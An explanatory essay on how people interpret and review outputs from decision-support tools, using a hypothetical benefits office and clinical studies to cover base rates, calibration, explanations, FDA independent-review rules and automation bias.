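# Human interpretation and review of decision-support outputs, and accountability for delegated decisions

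## How a decision-support tool fits into a decision

A decision-support tool produces output that informs a decision but leaves a person to make it. A doctor sees a warning that two drugs interact and decides whether to prescribe both anyway. A police officer sees a suspect's risk score and decides whether to charge. A caseworker opens the visa applications that software has placed at the top of the queue. Hospitals, police forces, courts and welfare offices use such tools, usually with the assurance that a person makes the final decision. The value of that assurance depends on what the person can see, understand and change. It is weaker when someone has to answer for a decision they based on an output they did not understand.

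### Support, automation and fixed rules

*Decision Systems Redux* (Power, Heavin and Keenan, 2019) traces the term "decision support system" to a 1971 article by the management researchers Gorry and Scott Morton. A few years earlier, Scott Morton had studied managers who used a screen and light pen to plan the production of laundry equipment. He and Gorry used the term for systems that help with decisions that can't be fully reduced to a routine. Power and colleagues write that automation suits routine decisions, where a program takes specified inputs and chooses among predefined solutions for one repetitive task, such as approving a loan or making a stock trade.

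A decision is solely automated when no person plays a meaningful part in it. Data protection law in the EU and the UK attaches special safeguards to such decisions, so it needs a test of when human involvement counts as meaningful. Whether software counts as decision support can vary from case to case within a single system. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) reports that Norway's immigration directorate automated its handling of citizenship and family-immigration applications, but only for approvals. Caseworkers see and decide only the applications the software could not approve.

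A decision-support tool differs from a machine that only applies a fixed rule. If a benefit stops when a claimant's savings pass a set limit, a computer can simply compare the savings with the limit. Whoever wrote the rule made the decision in advance, and anyone with the rule and the figures can repeat the calculation. A decision-support tool leaves the person using it with an open question, such as whether an odd pattern of deposits means undeclared work.

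A decision-support tool may run on simple rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, stresses in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that automation does not require AI. Decision support does not require it either. For example, a simple rule can trigger an alert when a prescription matches a recorded allergy. Machine learning mainly makes the output harder to anticipate. Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, described AI in a speech as generating answers that its programmers may neither foresee nor control.

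### What the tool hands over

Medicine has the longest list of decision-support outputs. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, lists alerts and reminders, order sets (ready-made bundles of tests and treatments), summaries of a patient's record, documentation templates and diagnostic support, among others. Outputs differ in how much judgment they leave to the reader. A risk score condenses many facts into one number, but someone still has to decide how high the score must be to act on it. With an alert, someone has already chosen that threshold. A ranking shows the order of the candidates but not how strong each one is, so the first name on the list may still be a weak candidate. A draft becomes the final text unless someone changes it. Even a summary limits a busy reader to the information the software included.

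The FDA has to decide where in this range regulation begins, because US law exempts some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must inform or influence a clinician's judgment without replacing or directing it, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for the recommendation independently. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but the same software stays under oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that clinicians facing a critical, time-sensitive decision are unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation.

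Palmiotto uses cases from migration and asylum to sort tools by how an authority uses their output. Some outputs route work, as when the UK sorted applications from resident EU citizens by complexity and assigned them to caseworkers with matching experience. Others place people under suspicion. A British tool for detecting sham marriages rates couples red or green, and a high-risk rating can lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days. Others serve as evidence. In Canada, a photo comparison by facial recognition software was the main evidence against two sisters whose refugee status the authorities revoked. A single risk score could be used in all three ways in turn, and the person reading it would need to know which use applied.

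### From data to outcome, and who acts

A hypothetical benefits office checks 10,000 claims a year, of which 200 (2 per cent) contain an overpayment. An officer who opened 50 claims at random would expect to find one overpayment. The office buys a tool that compares every claim with payroll and bank records and flags the claims that look wrong. An officer investigates each flagged claim and decides what, if anything, to do about it.

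For example, a claimant works irregular shifts in a warehouse. The data are her claim form and her employer's payroll return, which shows £300 more for March than she declared. The tool uses these to compute a score, which passes the threshold, so a flag appears on the officer's screen with the words "possible undeclared earnings". The officer has to interpret the flag, because the £300 could be from undeclared work, back pay from February, or a payroll clerk's typing error. The officer then acts by closing the flag, asking for payslips, or ordering the claimant to repay. The outcome affects the claimant, who may pay, appeal, or fall behind on the rent. Months later, a supervisor may review the file, or a whole year of files, to see whether the flags and the officers' responses were right.

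Before the officer sees a flag, the developer, who built the tool, has chosen which past cases to build it from and what counted as an overpayment in them. The deployer, here the benefits office, has chosen the tool, accepted or adjusted the threshold, and decided how many flags an officer must clear in a day and whether the payroll return itself appears on the screen. The officer is the decision-maker, with formal authority to act on the flag or ignore it.

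The person affected by a decision often knows the least about how it was made. Legal Action Group, a British charity, points out that people may get only a letter saying that their marriage is under investigation or that they face a benefit sanction, with no indication that automation played a role. Those who do find out can wait years for information about the tool.

Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, describes four points where a person might step in. An officer can give feedback while a model is being trained, a governance board can decide which tools to buy, an officer in the service can review outputs and correct errors, and a resident can tell the council that an output is wrong. A board that rejects a bad tool may prevent more errors than the officer handling live cases catches, though most discussion of "human review" is only about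 that officer.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the people doing a task with an AI system from the people overseeing it. In its example, a hospital uses a tool that highlights suspected bleeding on head scans. The radiologist who reads the scan and decides on treatment is doing the task. A senior radiologist who audits those decisions and a safety officer who watches for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy are overseeing it. One person can do both, since the paper also counts a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report as overseeing in real time. But the distinction shows a gap in many arrangements, including the benefits office, where an officer who sees one flag at a time can't easily notice that the tool has become less accurate over several months.

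### In, on and over the loop

Much of the writing on this subject describes the reviewer's position relative to a "loop". In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and a person *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. An organisation can use all three at once, with closer control where the stakes are higher.

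The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If every repayment demand in the benefits office needs an officer's approval, no letters go out until she acts, and she is in the loop. If letters go out after ten days unless she stops them, she is on the loop. A manager over the loop does not see the individual letters, but she may later notice that a third of the appeals succeeded.

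The second arrangement doesn't fit easily within the definition of decision support, because it's hard to name the person who decided to send a letter that nobody stopped. An office that works this way has a largely automated process that people can stop, regardless of how the tool is marketed.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ranks approving each case as the strongest and slowest of the three, but warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows a stricter account by the researchers Baum and Laux. They consider the person in the loop a component of the process, because it yields no output without her. On their view, oversight belongs to someone outside the process who can correct what it produces, and a routine approval step provides none. The two views may be similar in practice, since both make the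 value of an approval depend on whether the officer actually examined the claim.

Reviewing many decisions together can reveal patterns that no single file shows, for instance that most of the people flagged work irregular shifts. But the EDPS warns that when reviewers check a sample of past decisions, the harm may already have happened, and an error outside the sample may go unnoticed.

Writers do not use these terms consistently. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use "human-in-command" for the person with ultimate authority over a system. Their example, however, is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the system's predictions about safety in a clinical trial, which most people would call being in the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes the inconsistency to the separate origins of "in the loop" in aviation, autonomous weapons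 and machine learning, which allow it to describe a pilot preventing an accident, an officer authorising a strike or a user whose corrections help to train a model. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that careless use of the metaphor hides what the person does and makes systems look safer than they are. Their argument has merit, because a claimant who is told only that there is a human in the loop learns almost nothing about what that person sees or can stop.

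### Who picks the claims

Even if the officer in the benefits office may dismiss any flag and open any claim without a countersignature, the tool still determines most of what she does, because she doesn't have time to review 10,000 claims and so opens the flagged ones. If the tool misses an overpaid claim, it goes through without anyone having decided to let it through. Underpaid claimants never come up, because nobody built the tool to look for them.

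Herbert Simon's 1960 account of decision-making, which Power and colleagues adapt, divides a decision into intelligence (finding out that there is something to decide), design (working out the options) and choice. On this account, the officer still makes the choice, but much of the intelligence has moved to the tool. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, describe the same problem in legal terms. They argue that an automated step early in a process can rule out later outcomes even when a person contributes later, and that attention to the final step may distract from the earlier ones.

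Officers need some way to choose which claims to check. Without the tool they would choose by hunch or at random, and random selection finds one overpayment in every fifty claims. A decent tool will do better. Problems arise when an authority treats selection as though it did not affect the result. Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and gave those it rated riskier more scrutiny. When campaigners challenged the tool in court, the department replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The department withdrew the tool before the hearing. Palmiotto reports that applications from certain nationalities took longer and were more likely to be refused.

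The European Commission has made a better argument for treating tools that only distribute cases as low risk. If the sorting goes wrong, officials receive cases that don't suit their experience and pass them on by hand. This is reasonable where every case reaches an official, but it fails in the benefits office, where an unflagged claim doesn't reach anyone who could pass it on. The British sham-marriage tool has the same problem. Legal Action Group reports that officials must manually review every red referral before deciding whether to investigate. That review can correct a mistaken red rating, but it can't find couples who were wrongly rated green.

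The wording of an output can also influence the decision. "Possible undeclared earnings" and "payroll and claim differ for March" describe the same £300, but the first suggests the claimant may have done something wrong. The EDPS notes that outputs can frame the available choices and nudge users towards a conclusion. It cites a risk tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions under this kind of influence.

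The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a milder hypothetical case, in which a tool reads students' requests for help, assigns each a category and a priority, and drafts a reply before staff see the request. The post says that "the decision has been framed before the reviewer begins." It also considers how many steps it takes to disagree, which any deployer could check in an afternoon. If the benefits officer can accept a flag with one click but has to write a paragraph to dismiss it, she still has the authority to disagree, though using it takes her ten minutes each time.

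## What a person must know to interpret an output

Interpreting an output means working out what it is evidence for and how strong that evidence is. The benefits officer who sees "possible undeclared earnings" beside the warehouse worker's claim must do this before she can tell whether the flag justifies a phone call or a repayment demand. Most of the information she needs concerns the tool and the other 9,999 claims, so it isn't on her screen.

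### What the tool predicts

A tool can only predict something that its developer found recorded in old cases. If the benefits tool learned from claims that earlier officers had marked as overpaid, its score estimates how likely an officer would be to mark this claim the same way. But the officer has to decide whether the claimant owes the money, who made the mistake, and whether the office should try to recover it. If earlier officers never looked for some kind of overpayment, the data won't include it, and the tool will probably miss it too.

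*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind at a selective US university. It estimates the chance that the university would admit an applicant, based on its decisions in earlier years, and gives admissions officers a score from 1 to 10. The developers had sensible reasons to predict admission rather than university grades, since applicants don't have those grades yet and grades wouldn't capture everything the university wants from a class. A 9 means that the applicant looks like people the university used to admit, so an officer who takes it to mean "strong student" has misread it. The model's inputs included whether an applicant had family ties to the university, so if past officers favoured the children of graduates, the score may favour them too.

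### What a flag is worth

Suppose the benefits tool has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning that it flags 80 of every 100 overpaid claims, and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning that it leaves 90 of every 100 correct claims alone. Those figures sound good. Applied to the office's 10,000 claims, of which 200 contain an overpayment, they give this result:

| | Overpaid | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
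| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged claims, about 14 per cent, contain an overpayment. The rest are false alarms, because the base rate, the share of all claims that contain an overpayment, is low. There are 49 correct claims for every overpaid one, so even a small error rate among the correct claims produces more false alarms than correct flags.

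The flag is still useful. An officer who opens 50 flagged claims can expect to find seven overpayments, against one in 50 claims picked at random. But she can't work out the 14 per cent from the sensitivity and specificity alone. If the developer had tried the same tool on a batch of suspicious claims, one in ten of them overpaid, 47 per cent of the flags would have been right. A brochure could report that figure truthfully and still badly mislead this office.

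If the office raises the threshold, the tool might flag only 50 per cent of overpaid claims and 2 per cent of correct ones. The office then gets 296 flags, of which 34 per cent are for overpaid claims, and misses 100 overpayments instead of 40. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to miss an overpayment compared with flagging a correct claim.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, put this into a formula. A decision-maker should act when

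probability of the condition ÷ probability of its absence > cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a false negative.

If the office considers wrongly demanding repayment nine times as bad as missing an overpayment, it should demand repayment only when the odds of an overpayment exceed 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. If it considers needlessly asking for payslips only a tenth as bad as missing an overpayment, a probability of just over 9 per cent is enough to ask for them. The flag's 14 per cent probability is therefore high enough to justify asking for payslips but far too low to justify demanding repayment.

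Developers often settle the trade-off between missed findings and false alarms without discussing it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, tested a tool that called an X-ray abnormal whenever it put the probability above 0.5. Taken at face value, that cut-off implies that a missed fracture and a false alarm are equally bad, but a radiographer who sees only the word "abnormal" cannot know this.

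### Calibration and unfamiliar cases

The formula works only if the probabilities are right. A tool is calibrated if its scores match what happens, so that about 30 in every 100 claims scored at 30 per cent turn out to contain an overpayment. A tool can rank claims well without being calibrated. If it gives a score of 60 per cent to claims of which only 14 per cent are overpaid, it may still put the riskier claims above the safer ones. An officer can then use the ranking to decide what to open first, but quoting the 60 per cent in a file note would be a serious mistake. She can't discover that mistake from one claim. Somebody has to follow up many claims and compare the outcomes with the scores.

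Even a well-calibrated score describes groups of cases and leaves much uncertain about any one person. Lee and colleagues built two versions of the admissions tool by the same method, training one on a single year's applicants and the other on two years'. The versions were about equally accurate, and admission rates rose with the score in almost the same way for both. Yet they gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applicants, mostly in the middle of the range, where the decision was hardest. An applicant who received a 6 might have received an 8 if the developers had included another year of data, and the tool would have been working correctly in both cases.

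The officer also needs to know whether the case resembles those the tool was trained on. The X-ray tool that Rainey and colleagues tested was trained on a collection of more than 40,000 images of shoulders, arms and hands, and it did well on images held back from that collection. The researchers then gave it 21 examinations chosen at random from an Australian hospital's X-rays of the same part of the body, and it got 12 right. Nine of the 21 patients had an abnormality, so a tool that labelled every X-ray normal would also have got 12 right.

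Nothing about those X-rays would have shown a radiographer that the tool could not assess them reliably. The warehouse worker's claim poses the same problem. If the tool was trained mainly on data from people with fixed monthly salaries, it may flag irregular shifts as suspicious simply because they are irregular.

### Adding one's own evidence

An officer almost always knows something besides the output. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how to combine the two:

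new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds of an overpayment are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a piece of evidence appears in overpaid claims than in correct ones. The tool flags 80 per cent of overpaid claims and 10 per cent of correct ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying the prior odds by 8 gives odds of 8 to 49, which is the same 14 per cent probability as before.

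She can update the odds again as she learns more. Suppose she finds a payroll note saying that the March payment included arrears from February. If such notes appear in 20 per cent of false flags and 1 per cent of correct ones, the ratio is one-twentieth. The odds that the flag is correct fall to 8 to 980, a probability of less than 1 per cent, and she can close it.

Now suppose she opens the payroll return, sees the £300 difference, and counts it as a second reason for suspicion. If she multiplies by 8 again, the odds rise to 64 to 49 and the probability to 57 per cent. But the tool raised the flag because of that £300, so she has counted one fact twice. The second ratio should compare how often such a difference appears in flagged overpaid claims and in flagged correct claims. If every flag comes from a payroll difference like this one, it is equally common in both groups, so the ratio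 is 1 and the probability stays at 14 per cent. The arrears note changed the probability much more because the tool hadn't used it.

Agarwal and colleagues found that experts make this mistake. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists worked in four conditions: with the image alone, with the image and an AI prediction, with the image and the patient's clinical history, or with all three. The AI gave a probability for each possible disease. Because most of these diseases have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

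Showing radiologists the clinical history improved their average performance, but showing them the AI's predictions didn't, even though the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them. Their estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. They did better with the predictions when the AI was highly confident and worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also improved their performance when they were unsure themselves, and worsened it when they were confident.

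The researchers attribute this pattern to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same image. In the researchers' model, underweighting alone would still have left the radiologists better off with the AI than without it, but treating the readings as independent can make a person worse off for having seen good information. The researchers calculated that, unless radiologists could correct these errors, it would be best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone.

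This work first appeared in 2023 and used an algorithm from 2019, so its comparison of radiologists with AI is out of date. The errors are harder to dismiss because they lie in how people combine evidence, so a more accurate algorithm wouldn't automatically remove them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a newer experiment, also finds that people give AI recommendations too little weight when revising their beliefs.

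Evidence from ordinary hospital work is less clear. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracks radiologists' use of AI to diagnose pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Disagreement between the radiologists and the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. This is consistent with the radiologists learning when the AI was reliable, but also with their no longer checking it.

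### Whether explanations help

An explanation could, in principle, keep the officer from counting the same evidence twice. If the screen shows that the flag is based on the March payroll return, she knows that looking at the return again gives her no new evidence. An explanation could also show that a tool relies on something irrelevant.

Jabbour and colleagues tested that second hope in a randomised experiment in *JAMA* in 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were right 73 per cent of the time on two cases without AI. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a normal model and three from one the researchers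 had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction.

The normal model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The difference of about two points between the biased model's results could easily be chance, although the study can't rule out that explanations helped by as much as seven points.

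According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations revealed the model's bias by showing that it attended to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A bright patch over a bone shows what the model is attending to, and a doctor needs some knowledge of models to see why that is a concern.

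Other studies of image explanations are not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when the researchers added an explanation, but the second gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, one kind of explanation scored better than the others on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants weren't experts. Trust is also a poor measure of success, because an explanation that makes people trust a wrong output does harm.

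*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so it leaves open whether the explanations would have helped them catch incorrect advice.

Language models can explain themselves in ordinary prose, which removes some of the difficulty with heatmaps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points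 above the group without AI and 7.2 above the group with a bare diagnosis. The list produced no clear gain over having no AI.

However, the format also changed how accurate the advice was. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it gave a bare diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 65 per cent of cases. Part of the radiologists' improvement may therefore come from better advice. In an analysis of only the cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. But this analysis excluded the cases where the formats differed most, and a separate one that adjusted for correct advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

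Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to recognise errors, but their figures do little to support this. Where both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the diagnosis alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report the same combination in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Spitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. If it doesn't, checking the reasoning can still help a radiologist assess the argument for the diagnosis, but it won't tell her what the model relied on, which she needs to know to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

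### Whether showing uncertainty helps

A tool can also display how sure it is, but there is little evidence that this helps. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment saw probabilities, so they could tell when the AI was unsure, yet they performed worse with its help in those cases. Rainey and colleagues showed 94 radiographers and students a heatmap, then a diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The feedback improved accuracy in general, but not when the tool was wrong, nor for students looking at X-rays that showed a problem. The study can't isolate the effect of the percentage because it always came with a diagnosis. A confidence figure from a tool that gets 12 out of 21 right also needs calibrating before anyone should rely on it.

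In the admissions experiment, Lee and colleagues chose at random which of the two model versions' scores the officers would see for each applicant. The officers saw only that score, with no sign that an equally good model might give a different one, so the experiment didn't test a display of uncertainty, despite what the paper's title might suggest. The researchers then checked whether applicants did better when the higher of their two scores was shown.

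They did, by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that officers treated the score as one input among many and that their judgment offset its arbitrariness. That may be right, since the officers had recommendation letters that the models were not given, and they knew what the university wanted from that year's class.

The result is less reassuring for two reasons. First, it is compatible with an advantage of about one percentage point, which would matter a good deal when only about 4 per cent of the applicants with differing scores got in. Second, the experiment can't distinguish officers who weighed the score wisely from officers who barely looked at it. Admission rates rose with the score, but that would happen even if every officer ignored it, as long as the score predicts the university's usual decisions. Showing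 officers both scores would tell them more directly how easily a 6 could have been a different score, and it would make a good follow-up experiment.

### The American test of independent review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation in the US. To qualify, the software must support a clinician's judgment, work with medical information such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines, and not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must also allow independent review, so the exemption depends on whether a clinician can interpret the software.

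In its current guidance on that last criterion, the FDA (2026) recommends that developers state in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it uses and how it arrives at a recommendation. They should also describe the underlying data well enough for a clinician to judge whether it represents her own patients, and report how the software performed in validation studies. The output should point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's record. Developers may meet the criterion in another way. These recommendations cover much of what the benefits officer lacks, but they don't mention calibration or the base rate.

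In one of the agency's examples, a program uses the daily step counts of patients with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options. It passes the test, partly because it shows the clinician how many days of data are missing. Another program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, suggests what to do after a mammogram. It fails because the clinician can't see which information it took from the record, which variables drove the recommendation, or how the training cases varied in breast density or ethnicity, which she would need to know to judge whether even this large dataset includes patients like hers.

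According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software had to offer a list of treatments before the 2026 revision, but the FDA now won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A list at least reminds a doctor that alternatives exist, but the radiologists who received GPT-4's lists gained little from them, so the old requirement may not have protected patients much.

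*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision is time-critical enough to keep the software under regulation.

A bigger weakness is that the criterion concerns what the developer intends and makes available. The clinicians in Jabbour's study were shown the basis of the prediction and still made mistakes. Their tool analyzed X-rays, so it would have counted as a device anyway, but nothing suggests that people use explanations better when the software is exempt. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need to test usability. A more demanding test would include some deliberately wrong recommendations and measure how many of them the clinicians caught.

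Clinicians also can't infer from a device's regulatory authorisation that it has been tested for its effect on patient outcomes. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 AI devices the agency had authorised, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

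The FDA is consulting on devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading the devices' risk by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the companies held responsible for safety and performance because, they say, a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it.

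A doctor seeing one patient at a time can't check a tool's calibration or training data. The developer doesn't know how common a disease is in her clinic or what the patient has just told her. The deployer could supply the local disease rate, and in a public body the law may require officials to ask about the person's circumstances.

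## Whether people notice when the output is wrong

A doctor who can't check a tool's calibration may still notice that a particular output is wrong because it conflicts with what the patient has told her or with what she sees on the scan. Leaving the final decision to a person is a safeguard only if people notice wrong outputs fairly often. Researchers usually test this by mixing wrong outputs with right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones people accept.

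### Counting the mistakes

Over-reliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Each has its own rate:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, and each case came with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50 per cent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5 per cent of the right ones. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rate for wrong recommendations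 may be slightly higher.

After each case, the participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points accordingly, so they had plenty of evidence that the tool was wrong about half the time. They also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones, which suggests that some of them had doubts but accepted the advice anyway.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking the evidence oneself, is one possible cause of over-reliance. The idea comes from aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. But a radiologist can accept a wrong output without this bias. She may study the X-ray carefully and make the same mistake as the tool, one she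 might have made without it.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides the errors that automation bias produces into two kinds. An error of commission is following a wrong output. In the benefits office, the tool flags 980 correct claims, and an officer makes this error if she demands repayment on one of them because of the flag. An error of omission is failing to act because the tool gave no prompt. The tool also leaves 40 overpaid claims unflagged. If one of those claimants rings about a change of address, and the officer opens the file but doesn't check the earnings because there is no flag, she makes an error of omission. The office will probably never count it, since nobody rechecks the unflagged claims.

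How often people agree with a tool is easy to record, but it doesn't show on its own whether they have automation bias. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, and two officers each accept 90 of its outputs. The first rejects exactly the ten wrong outputs. The second rejects ten at random, and so accepts about nine of the ten wrong ones. Their agreement rates are identical, but the over-reliance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs accepted, is zero for the first officer and about 90 per cent for the second. This is why the falling disagreement between hospital radiologists and their blood-clot tool was hard to interpret.

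Agreeing with a good tool can also be the right thing to do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, and the same share of healthy women got a correct all-clear. To show bias, researchers need outputs known to be wrong and, ideally, a record of how people judge the same cases without the tool.

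### Planted errors

In the best-known medical experiment of this kind, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on the standard scale of how suspicious it looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

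When the suggested category for a mammogram was correct, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80 per cent of the time and the most experienced 82 per cent. When the suggestion was wrong, experience helped more, but even the most experienced radiologists were right only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the least experienced. Sánchez treats evidence from single studies and simulated reading sessions as a signal for further research, which seems fair for an experiment with 27 people.

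Training in how AI fails doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which version each participant had received.

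The group given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and the group given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent. The raw difference was 11.6 percentage points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment. For the leading diagnosis alone, the raw difference was 14.4 points and the adjusted difference was 18.3.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they cover all six cases and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw difference on the cases with errors was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may not have seen the errors. The trial shows that these physicians were still vulnerable to wrong recommendations after 20 hours of training, but it doesn't show whether the training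 helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

### Whether the machine makes a difference

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to this kind of experiment on the grounds that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor who hears from a respected colleague that a patient has pneumonia may also stop looking for a blood clot. On this view, Qazi's trial shows only that doctors do worse with bad information than with good information. Calling the result automation bias assumes that getting the information from a machine made a difference.

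An experiment could test for automation bias by giving people the same wrong information and telling some that it came from a computer and others that it came from a colleague. A third group would get no suggestion, to show how often people make the same mistake unprompted. More errors under the computer label than under the colleague label would be evidence of automation bias. Jabbour's pneumonia study included unaided cases and found that the biased model's wrong outputs made clinicians do worse than they did without AI, but it had no group that received the same advice from a human.

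In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran the comparison of labels with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, attributed either to a colleague or to an algorithm. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark with simple arithmetic. The proposed mark was too harsh for some teachers, whose pupil deserved 8, and too lenient for others, whose pupil deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

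When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought an algorithm had. This difference is 0.20 points, or 14 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 22 per cent comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points. When the proposed mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no detectable difference.

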